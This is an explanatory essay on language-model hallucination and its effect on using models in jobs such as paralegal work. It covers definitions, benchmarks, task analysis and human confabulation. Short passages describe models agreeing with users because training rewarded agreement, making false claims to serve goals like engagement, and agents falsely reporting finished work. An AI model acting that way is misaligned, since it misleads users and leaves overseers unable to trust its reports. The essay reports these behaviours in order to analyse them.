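# Hallucination in Language Models as a Barrier to Their Use in Occupations

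## Language models at work and the problem of false statements

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people in many occupations use them to draft letters, write software, answer questions and summarise documents. The models sometimes state false things in the same fluent and assured prose as true ones. Researchers call this hallucination: a model presents a claim as true, and by the standard the task sets, the claim is false or lacks support. (Other definitions compete with this one.)

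In a hypothetical case, someone gives a model a twelve-page contract for office cleaning and asks for a one-page summary. The summary is clear and well organised, with the correct parties, price and three-year term. But it also includes a clause that is not in the contract, allowing either side to end the agreement on thirty days' notice. Many contracts of this kind have such a clause, so the error does not look out of place, and a reader will find it only by checking the contract.

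The harm done by the false sentence in the summary depends on what the reader does with it. A student who relies on the summary for a class exercise loses a mark or two. A paralegal, who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision, might be preparing the summary for a client. If she checks it against the contract, she loses a few minutes. If she does not, the client may give thirty days' notice, stop paying, and turn out to owe two more years of fees. A judge who relies on the summary in a dispute over whether that contract had ended could find for the wrong party. Correcting that ruling would take an appeal, which the losing party might not be able to afford.

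Current language models do much skilled work well. As early as 2025, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) found that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work on tasks from 44 occupations. But models still hallucinate. The top scorer on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, answered 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. The question is therefore where hallucination matters.

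### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method splits this into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", the four remaining words and the full stop.

The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generate those steps the same way.

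Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the opening "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". To get the probability of a word, raise the constant e to the power of its score and divide by the total for all four words:

p("all") = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^−0.5) = 3.32 / 7.49 ≈ 0.44

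The other three probabilities are 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. So "all" is the most likely next word, although another word will follow more than half the time.

Developers can sharpen or flatten these odds by dividing every score by a number, the temperature, before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. Near zero the software almost always picks the top token. A low temperature mainly makes the output repeatable and does not cure hallucination. If the most likely continuation of the contract summary is a notice clause that the contract lacks, the model will produce that clause on nearly every run.

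The probability of a whole passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This product measures how likely the passage is as text, given everything before it. In the contract case, the preceding text includes the contract itself, which is why most of the summary is right, but a stock phrase from other contracts can also be likely text.

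### What training adds

The probabilities come from training, and the first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position compare the model's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the example above, the true next word is "all", so the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.08, the penalty would have been about 2.53. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into scores, to lower the average penalty. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, some of which were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens.

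A good deal of knowledge gets into the weights this way, because predicting text well often requires it. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2" and another naming Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model that reliably predicts how such sentences end has learned some arithmetic and some literary history. But training measures only how well the model predicts the next token. Developers filter the text for quality, but if a false sentence gets through, training rewards predicting it just as it rewards predicting a true one.

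Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this later training, describes the resulting model as getting its knowledge from pretraining, its form from the worked examples and its taste from the preferences. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming. The model gets positive feedback when its answer passes a check. This method trains for correctness directly, but only on tasks that have such a check, and there is no check for a contract summary as simple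 as the one for a sum.

A language model's wording does not show whether a statement is true. Models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's date of birth follows no such pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. People often hesitate or become vague when they do not know something, and readers have learned to watch for that. This habit misleads readers of a model's output, because a model can produce polished prose without having the fact.

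The probabilities are a limited guide to a model's uncertainty about the facts. A low probability may only mean that several wordings would do equally well, as with "all" and "the" above. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity carried signals of whether its answers were accurate, but someone reading a contract summary does not see that activity.

Whole documents can also score well on quality and still contain false statements. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives models 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing contracts in a company takeover, and checks each result against the source documents. It counts a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Among the top fifteen entries, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of the grading criteria, 96.0%, but also produced the most material hallucinations,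 1.68 per task. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria and produced 0.03 per task. A supervisor who judged the two models only by how well they covered the assignment would have little reason to prefer Astra, though on this evidence it is much safer to rely on.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Whether a model that hallucinates can do a paralegal's job depends on the task. A paralegal summarises contracts, drafts routine letters, checks citations, keeps files in order and arranges meetings, and the likelihood and consequences of a false statement differ for each. Economists who study automation have for some time treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks and analysed the tasks individually. The standard American list is O\*NET, which breaks 923 occupations down into 18,796 tasks, or about twenty each, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026).

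Estimates of automation risk can differ greatly depending on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts the best-known case. Frey and Osborne had experts score each of 702 US occupations as a whole, and put 47% of them at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn then allowed for the variety of tasks inside each occupation, and the share at high risk fell to between 9 and 14% across OECD countries. Both estimates predate today's models, so the percentages are no longer very informative, but the gap between them still shows how much the unit of analysis can matter.

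An occupation's task list is an average. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that an occupation combines jobs with different task profiles, so a language model may be more suitable for one paralegal's job than for another's. The tasks on a list also differ in importance. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimated in January 2026 how much of each occupation its models could perform, it weighted every task by the models' success rate and by the task's importance in the job. The models succeeded less often on longer tasks.

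A more serious difficulty is that some tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job. A paralegal who summarises a contract also learns what is in it, and when the client rings a month later to ask about giving notice, she may remember that there was no such clause. If a model writes the summary, that knowledge is lost. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites work by Garicano, Li and Wu which finds that the effects of AI depend on how easily tasks separate from the jobs around them. In the economic framework that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out, production needs every one of its tasks, so a single task that nobody dares give to a model keeps a person in the process, however well the model does the others. These are reasons to look at a task's neighbours as well as the task, but they do not justify asking about whole occupations.

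### Three ways of using a model

The harm a hallucination does in a given task depends largely on how people use the output. Sometimes the model only offers suggestions to a worker who is doing the task herself. A paralegal, for example, might read a contract, write her own summary, and ask the model which clauses people tend to overlook. If the model suggests a notice clause that the contract doesn't contain, she looks for it, fails to find it and moves on. As long as she checks each suggestion, a hallucination mostly wastes her time.

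A model can also draft a contract summary that a worker checks and signs. She is then responsible for the summary, and the harm from a false clause depends on how well she checks it. Careful checking should not be taken for granted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust the output of AI systems without enough scrutiny, and a summary that is correct except for one clause encourages it. Checking also takes time, and if the worker has to reread the whole contract, she may lose most of the time the draft saved.

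In unattended use, no person checks the output before it takes effect, so every hallucination goes through unless an automatic check stops it. The summary might go straight to the client, or into a database that other software uses to send out notices of termination. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human oversight, make unattended use easier to set up. The same report notes that they also leave people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

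The people around the model determine which of these arrangements is in place, and the arrangement can be mislabeled. A paralegal who signs forty drafts an hour without opening the contracts is running an unattended system, even if the office manual calls it something else.

This also makes the available statistics on use hard to interpret. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little or no further input. In September 2025, it found that 77% of business use through its API, the channel by which other software calls the model, was automated, against about half of use on its Claude.ai website. For blog posts and articles, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* found that the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, had a single human prompt. These figures measure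 how much people delegate, but not whether anyone read the result before it went out, which is the fact most needed to judge the harm a hallucination can do.

### The decision and its steps

Someone in each workplace has to decide whether a model may do a given task, and in which of these three ways. They first need to define what counts as a hallucination in that task, because a summary and a short story are judged by different standards, and nobody can count errors they haven't defined. Next they need to consider the cause, which helps predict which parts of the work will attract false statements. They can then measure how often false statements occur in that kind of work and compare the rate with how much error the task can tolerate, given the harm an error does and the effort of checking. If the rate is too high, they can lower it, catch more of the errors before anyone acts on them,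 or leave the task to people. The answers will differ between a law office, a hospital ward and a newsroom, and in some of these places the main obstacle to using a model may be something other than hallucination.

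## Deciding what counts as a hallucination in a given task

The thirty-day notice clause in the contract summary is a hallucination because the contract has no such clause. The same statement would be correct in an article about typical terms in cleaning contracts. Deciding whether a sentence in a model's output is a hallucination requires choosing something to check it against, and researchers' choices have changed as language models have taken on new tasks.

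### How the word came to cover so much

The word "hallucination" entered computing through image processing, where it often had a positive sense. A program that sharpened a blurred photograph "hallucinated" the missing detail. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces this earlier use. In work on text, the word has usually meant a fault. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", so a translation that only got one number wrong would not count.

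Research on summaries set a lower bar for what counts as a hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if the rest was good. For each of 500 BBC articles, their annotators checked five one-sentence summaries, four written by machines and one by a journalist. The journalists' sentences often contained true details that were not in the article, and under this definition those details are hallucinations too.

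Chatbots then began answering questions without a source document, so researchers broadened the word to cover fluent statements that are false about the world. Some have broadened it much further. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes "ethical violations" such as defamation. A category that wide is hard to use in a workplace, because checking for defamation and checking a date are different jobs.

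### Checking against the source and against the world

Two pairs of terms come up in nearly all of this research. The first pair is intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the source article dates US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Another summary of the same article states that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article never mentions China.

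If the contract summary had given the term as five years instead of three, the error would be an intrinsic hallucination. The invented notice clause is extrinsic, and it takes more work to catch. A checker can find the passage about the term and compare the two numbers, but she has to read all twelve pages to establish that the contract has no notice clause.

Faithfulness is agreement with the source document, and factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. An output can have either without the other. Maynez and colleagues used an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system wrote of the "2016 London mayoral election", which was correct but unfaithful because the article did not give the year. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where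 they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is factually correct but the wrong answer because the document says Mars.

Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may add true information that isn't in its source, but they favoured allowing it where it makes the summary better. They had in mind texts such as sports reports, which readers enjoy more when the writer knows the game. A paralegal's supervisor would probably disagree, because a client can't tell what she signed from a summary that mixes the contract's terms with true remarks about the law.

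The meanings of these terms have changed over time. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, regardless of any document the user supplied. Anyone comparing published rates of extrinsic hallucination needs to check which definition each paper uses.

### A definition with the standard written in

Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case because specialists would disagree about whether the reply is a hallucination. Someone who works on summaries would say the model contradicted its source, while someone who works on general question answering would say the reply is true.

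Their solution is a definition with components that must be defined for each task. The largest is the reference world model, W, the source that determines what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. Formally, W consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible interaction histories, and rules for which combinations are allowed. A view function, V, selects the part of W available to the model for a given input x. A conflict policy, P, specifies which source takes precedence when two disagree. A truth function, T, labels each claim as true, false or unknown.

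To judge an output y, split it into its separate claims, C(y). The output hallucinates if at least one of them is false:

y hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false, given W and P

In the Holmes case, whether the model's reply is true depends on the task. In a reading-comprehension exercise, W is the passage and the policy is that the passage takes precedence, so the reply is false. At a tourist information desk, W is London, so the reply is true, and it would be a mistake to give a visitor the Baker Street address as the home of a real person.

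Liu and colleagues also work through an invented news article on the quarterly earnings of a company called TechCorp. The company took in $2.1 billion, less than the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and its chief executive blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia. In the model's summary, TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and the chief executive praised a strong performance. W is the article, the model is given all of it, and no other source overrides it. The revenue claim is true, but the claims about beating expectations and about the praise are false, and either one would make the summary a hallucination.

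Whether the revenue claim is correct depends on the task. If TechCorp corrects its accounts a month later and lowers the figure to $2.0 billion, "TechCorp's third-quarter revenue was $2.1 billion" is still right in a summary of the original article but wrong in an analyst's spreadsheet of current figures.

A false answer counts as a hallucination even if the model had no access to the information that would have corrected it. In another of their examples, a model without access to the prize records answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. Likewise, if a paralegal pastes in only the first ten pages of a contract and the model reports that there is no arbitration clause, a clause on page eleven makes the report false. Knowing what the model had access to helps in working out what to fix. In this case, the paralegal needs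 to paste in the whole contract.

The definition is less helpful when a claim's truth is unknown, because it counts only false claims. When a model says that Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million, Liu and colleagues mark the claim as unknown and leave it out. Many extrinsic hallucinations could be left out for the same reason. For a contract, this is easy to fix with a rule that the document is complete. Any clause that is not in it does not exist, so the notice clause is false. A news article leaves out a great deal that is true, so a claim's absence from the article does not show that the claim is false. For summaries of articles, it is safer to count unsupported claims as well as false ones, and then list any additions that the reader would welcome.

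The formula is also in some tension with the commentary around it. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and to exclude cases where a model is uncertain but training has pushed it to sound sure. The formula cannot separate these cases because it covers only claims. An employer can also judge only the claims, so the formula is more useful to her than the commentary. She will still have to choose a reference for open questions, where no complete one exists. Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded, dated source, such as a particular version of a set of clinical guidelines.

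### Confident errors and admitted doubt

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucination should mean confident incorrectness, and treats an answer as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. If a model asked for a date answers "I'm not sure, but possibly 1987" and is wrong, the error is not a hallucination under this definition. The paper draws this distinction because a wrong answer in a confident tone gives the reader no cue to check it.

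Kim and colleagues then divide the errors with what they call a re-elicitation test. They repeat each question the model got wrong in different words, without adding hints, and vary the instructions and settings such as temperature. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If no attempt succeeds but the model expresses doubt in at least one, they label the error expressed uncertainty. If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation, a term borrowed from clinical work on memory.

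They tried this on trivia questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. About ten rewordings were enough for the labels to settle. More rewordings can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, and never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. The labels also depended heavily on the instructions:

| Share of wrongly answered questions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
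|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One added instruction invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Inviting the model to admit ignorance turned most of the confabulations into expressed uncertainty. That is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for a model, but it exposes an awkward feature of the scheme, which labels the question rather than the answer someone received. A model may give a confident wrong answer to the original wording and admit doubt only under the added instruction. Kim and colleagues would label that question expressed uncertainty, even though the person who used the original wording was misled. In a workplace, it makes more sense to judge the output as delivered. The re-elicitation test is better kept for diagnosis, because if rewording the instruction fixes the error, the model may not need new information.

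An admission of doubt should also be attached to the claim in doubt. A client who reads "The contract may allow thirty days' notice; I could not find the clause" knows what to check. A warning at the foot of every summary that details may be inaccurate doesn't help her find the error, and an invented clause in the summary still counts as a hallucination.

In practice, researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as unfaithfulness to a source and 4% as inconsistency within a single response. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination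 from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but the audit alone is reason to distrust a hallucination rate that comes without a definition, because a model that often answers "I don't know" could look bad in one paper and good in another.

The meaning of "confabulation" is no more settled. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. In their example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, even though its instructions were identical. Because the right answer sometimes appears, Kim and colleagues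 would call this a semantic illusion and keep "confabulation" for errors that never go away. The two papers share an author, Yarin Gal, but use the word in nearly opposite senses.

### Errors that are easy to confuse with hallucination

Some faults in a model's work need a different check or fix than hallucinations do. Managers will be tempted to call every fault a hallucination, but a rate that combines them is hard to act on.

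Omission is the most important of these. If the cleaning contract renews automatically for another three years and the summary leaves that out, the summary can harm the client even if every sentence in it is true. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts omission as hallucination, along with failures to follow instructions about length or format. It is better to count omissions separately, because finding them means checking that each clause in the contract appears in the summary, whereas finding hallucinations means checking that each sentence in the summary has a basis in the contract. Published tests mostly check for hallucinations. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that all of them tested for fabrication but only 18% tested for omission. Just three touched on statements that are true but mislead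 through framing or emphasis. A model with an excellent hallucination rate may therefore never have been tested for omissions.

Bad reasoning is harder to classify. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts logical errors as hallucinations, and even true statements that a model reached by faulty steps, because the model was right only by luck. That may be sensible for a developer, but someone who uses the output needs a rule she can apply to the text itself. If a model reads twelve invoices correctly but adds them up wrongly, the total is false and counts as a hallucination. It is still useful to record that the cause was arithmetic, because a calculator would fix it. If the model describes a lease accurately but recommends a foolish time to leave it, that is a failure of judgement rather than a hallucination, and a checker who compares claims with documents will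 not catch it.

Whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination depends on the standard used to judge it. Bang and colleagues describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo, in 2021, as the most recent Summer Olympics. The right answer was Paris by December 2024, when they were writing the example, but they do not call the model's answer a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts a similar argument by Augenstein and colleagues that judging factuality takes an outside authority, while hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use. This works well when the evidence is a document at hand, such as a contract, but badly when it is the training data, which an employer normally cannot inspect. Bang and colleagues themselves had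 to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. A travel agent whose model quotes last year's visa rules has misinformed a customer, so a definition of hallucination for that job should count the error and specify the date on which the facts must hold.

Deception differs from hallucination in its cause, which cannot be identified from the output alone. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the false claim may serve an objective, such as keeping the user engaged. Only further evidence, such as whether the behaviour changes with the incentives, can favour one explanation over another. Shi and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include hallucination,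 which they class as "behavioral deception" to distinguish it from strategic deception. All three cases are false claims and should be counted, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because better calibration does little about a model that misleads in pursuit of a goal.

Users sometimes ask for invention. *Confabulation* (2024) is part of a small body of work arguing that hallucinations are not inherently harmful, and Xu and colleagues exempt creative fiction from their category of fabricated facts because a short story does not present its events as true. The exemption applies to specific tasks rather than a whole genre of writing. A copywriter may want an invented slogan but not an invented customer testimonial, and a historical novelist may want imaginary conversations set on real dates.

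AI agents can make false statements about their own actions, a type of error that older definitions did not anticipate. Liu and colleagues describe an agent instructed to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent announces that it will click Submit and issues the command. The reference world is the page, which has no such button, so the claim is false. They distinguish this from a planning error, in which an agent reads the page correctly but chooses a poor action. The same test applies to an office agent that reports having emailed a supplier. The report is a hallucination if the mail server's log has no record of a message. If the agent emailed the wrong supplier and reported that accurately, it made a different kind of mistake. False reports of finished work deserve particular attention because people have little reason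 to go back and do a job that appears to be done.

Finally, some hallucinations hardly matter. Whether one is material, meaning it misleads the reader on a point of substance, depends on what the reader will use the text for. A wrong house number for one of the parties is a minor slip in a summary of the price and term, but it is material in a notice letter that has to reach that address.

### Writing a definition for one task

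Suppose a team meets to plan an office move. Software transcribes the recording, and a model summarizes the transcript. A definition of hallucination for this task takes about half a page and could read as follows.

1. Describe the readers and what they will do. The summary goes to the team and to a manager who was away. They will act on it without listening to the recording.
2. Name the reference, and separate it from what the model sees. The reference is the recording. The model sees only the transcript, so if the software heard "fifteen desks" as "fifty", a summary with fifty desks is false even though the model copied its input faithfully. Count the error, and note that the transcript caused it.
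3. Decide which source wins. A later statement in the meeting overrides an earlier one, and the recording overrides the agenda. The company's accounts do not override what somebody said, because the summary is a record of the meeting.
4. Fix the unit of counting and the treatment of additions. Each decision, task, owner, date, sum and attributed opinion is one claim. Any of these with no basis in the recording counts, even if it later proves true. The model may spell out an abbreviation, provided it does so correctly.
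5. Set a rule for doubt. "No owner agreed" is an acceptable thing to write. Turning a possibility into a decision counts as a hallucination.
6. List what is material: a wrong or invented decision, task, owner, deadline or sum. Everything else is minor. Omissions get their own tally.

Applied to a few lines of a summary, the definition gives these results:

| In the meeting | In the summary | Label |
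|---|---|---|
| Ana suggested that May might be possible | The team will move in May | Material hallucination |
| Nobody offered to call the removal firm | Tom will call the removal firm | Material hallucination |
| Nobody offered to call the removal firm | The removal firm needs a call; no owner agreed | Correct |
| Tom put the budget at £40,000; the accounts show £45,000 | Tom put the budget at £40,000 | Correct |
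| Ana spoke first | Tom opened the discussion | Minor hallucination |
| The team decided to keep its phone number | Nothing | Omission |

Before anyone uses the definition to measure a model, two people should label the same batch of summaries separately and compare results. Maynez and colleagues ran two pilot studies with their annotators before the main one. Xu and colleagues wrote their own categories and labelled their test set themselves, yet pairs of annotators agreed on only about 81% of items. In the office-move summary, annotators are most likely to disagree about how firm a suggestion must be to count as a decision. A sentence or two in the definition, with an example, can settle that.

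## How model hallucination differs from human confabulation

People who attended the office-move meeting can misreport it too. A colleague may say in good faith that Tom agreed to call the removal firm, and may even remember how he said it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false memory or explanation without intending to deceive. Some researchers think the word fits language models better than "hallucination" does. Whether they are right matters to employers because anyone who works with other people learns to judge when they are likely to be mistaken, and that experience would carry over to models if models went wrong in the same way.

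### Confabulation after brain damage

Doctors know confabulation best from Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory loss that follows a shortage of vitamin B1, most often in people who have drunk heavily for years. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old patient, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed in the early 2000s. C told staff at his London hospital that he was 42, that the year was 1976, and that the hospital was where he normally lived. He said his brother had emigrated, though his brother was visiting him every week. His IQ was 90, not far below the estimated 101 before his illness.

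Much of what C said had once been true. He claimed to have worked as an aircraft technician the year before, and he had been one 30 years earlier. His errors also clustered around his own life. On a standard set of questions he confabulated 11 times about events in his past and 9 times about the present time and place, but only twice about general knowledge, where healthy volunteers averaged five. (An earlier patient of Kopelman's confabulated about general knowledge as well.)

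A listener who doesn't know the patient usually can't tell that a confabulation is false. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, describe a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed admission to the neurology ward. MG said the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In their studies, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre. Most were habits or repeated events that the patient misremembered as a single recent event.

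In 1987 Kopelman divided confabulations into two kinds. Spontaneous ones come unprompted and can be elaborate, while provoked ones are brief wrong answers to questions that test memory. He observed that healthy people make errors much like the provoked kind once their memory of a story has faded. Dalla Barba and La Corte find the division useful but object that many confabulations fit neither kind.

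A general urge to fill gaps in memory, the popular explanation for confabulation, looks like a poor explanation for most of the severely amnesic patients studied in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996). Six of the 16 patients were classed as spontaneous confabulators, which required acting on a confabulation, such as by packing a suitcase for an imagined trip, and not just talking about it. The researchers asked 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?", mixed in with 15 ordinary ones. Twelve healthy people answered 0.8 of the fake questions on average, the spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered no fake questions at all. However, groups this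 small could have hidden a moderate tendency, and three patients did answer more fake questions than any healthy person.

Another of their experiments separated the groups cleanly. Patients watched a series of 120 pictures, some of which recurred, and said of each whether they had already seen it in that series. An hour later they did it again with the same pictures, but different ones recurred, and they had to ignore the first session. The score was the rise in false alarms relative to correct recognitions:

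time confusion = (false alarms ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ hits in run 1)

Every spontaneous confabulator who took this test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy volunteer. The confabulators had stored the pictures but couldn't tell whether a picture felt familiar from the current session or the previous one.

Seventeen years later, Schnider developed this into a theory in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013). He argues that a region at the base of the frontal lobes marks memories that do not belong to the present, 200 to 300 milliseconds after they arise and before the person has recognised what they are. When this filter fails, the person mistakes an old habit for a current duty. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving therapy sessions because she believed she had her own patients to see.

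Other researchers think the failure happens later. Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch favour an account in which the brain retrieves a memory but fails to check whether its content is right. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye emphasise confusion over a memory's source, as when somebody mistakes something imagined for something seen. Schnider accepts that several mechanisms may be at work, and that his filter explains only the patients who confuse past and present reality. Provoked confabulation remains puzzling. In the 1996 study, patients who produced more false words in a memory test also recalled more correct ones, which led the researchers to suggest that searching a damaged memory more broadly brings back more of both.

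### Healthy people who misreport themselves

Confabulation in the wider sense does not require an injury. In a survey described in 1977, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that psychologists have drawn too much from this case, because not knowing what caused a decision is different from being unable to observe oneself deciding. That may be a good defence of introspection, but the passers-by's stated reasons are still a poor guide to what influenced their choices.

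In a later experiment, people explained choices they had never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the other face. According to Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, participants missed 308 of the 354 switches, or 87%. They then justified a preference for the face they had turned down. The British Psychological Society's summary of the study reports no differences in emotion, detail or confidence between reasons for real choices and reasons for switched ones. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording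 statistically and found very few differences. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the effect with jam and tea as well, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

Unlike these quick judgements, which mattered little to anyone, John Dean's testimony mattered a great deal. Dean, who had been President Nixon's White House lawyer, described dozens of meetings to the Senate committee on Watergate in 1973, in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. It then emerged that Nixon had taped his meetings. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the transcripts and found that hardly a word of Dean's account of one key meeting was accurate. Dean said Nixon began by asking him to sit down and praising his work, but neither is on the tape. Yet Dean was right about what mattered most, that there was a cover-up and that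 Nixon knew of it.

### The dispute over the word

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has used Dean to argue that model errors should be called confabulation. In his view, a brain stores memories as changes in connection strengths, not as files, and rebuilds each memory from them. True and false recollections therefore come from the same process, and he thinks models work in much the same way. The best reply is that Dean was present at the events he described, which kept his account close to the truth even where the details were wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it had no experience of an event to recall, even roughly.

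In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object to the word "hallucination" on psychiatric grounds, because it means a perception without a stimulus and a language model perceives nothing. They argue that "confabulation" conveys that a model makes things up without implying consciousness, though they concede that fewer people know the term. But their definition of confabulation includes a false memory, and details that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect. Both presuppose someone who remembers and could have recognised the mistake, so the new word also implies a mind. They also recommend human oversight by likening a model to the left half of the brain running without the right, but the analogy is poor evidence for that recommendation.

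Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that such a likeness should not reassure us. He writes in *Humans versus Machines* that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, whereas models produce true and false statements alike by reconstructing which words are likely, and never check them. His point about causes is sound, but the contrast with people is weaker than it looks, because Dean's accurate and inaccurate memories also came from one process of reconstruction. The claim that models never check their statements is also out of date. Models with access to search or a calculator can check some of what they write, though nothing guarantees that they will.

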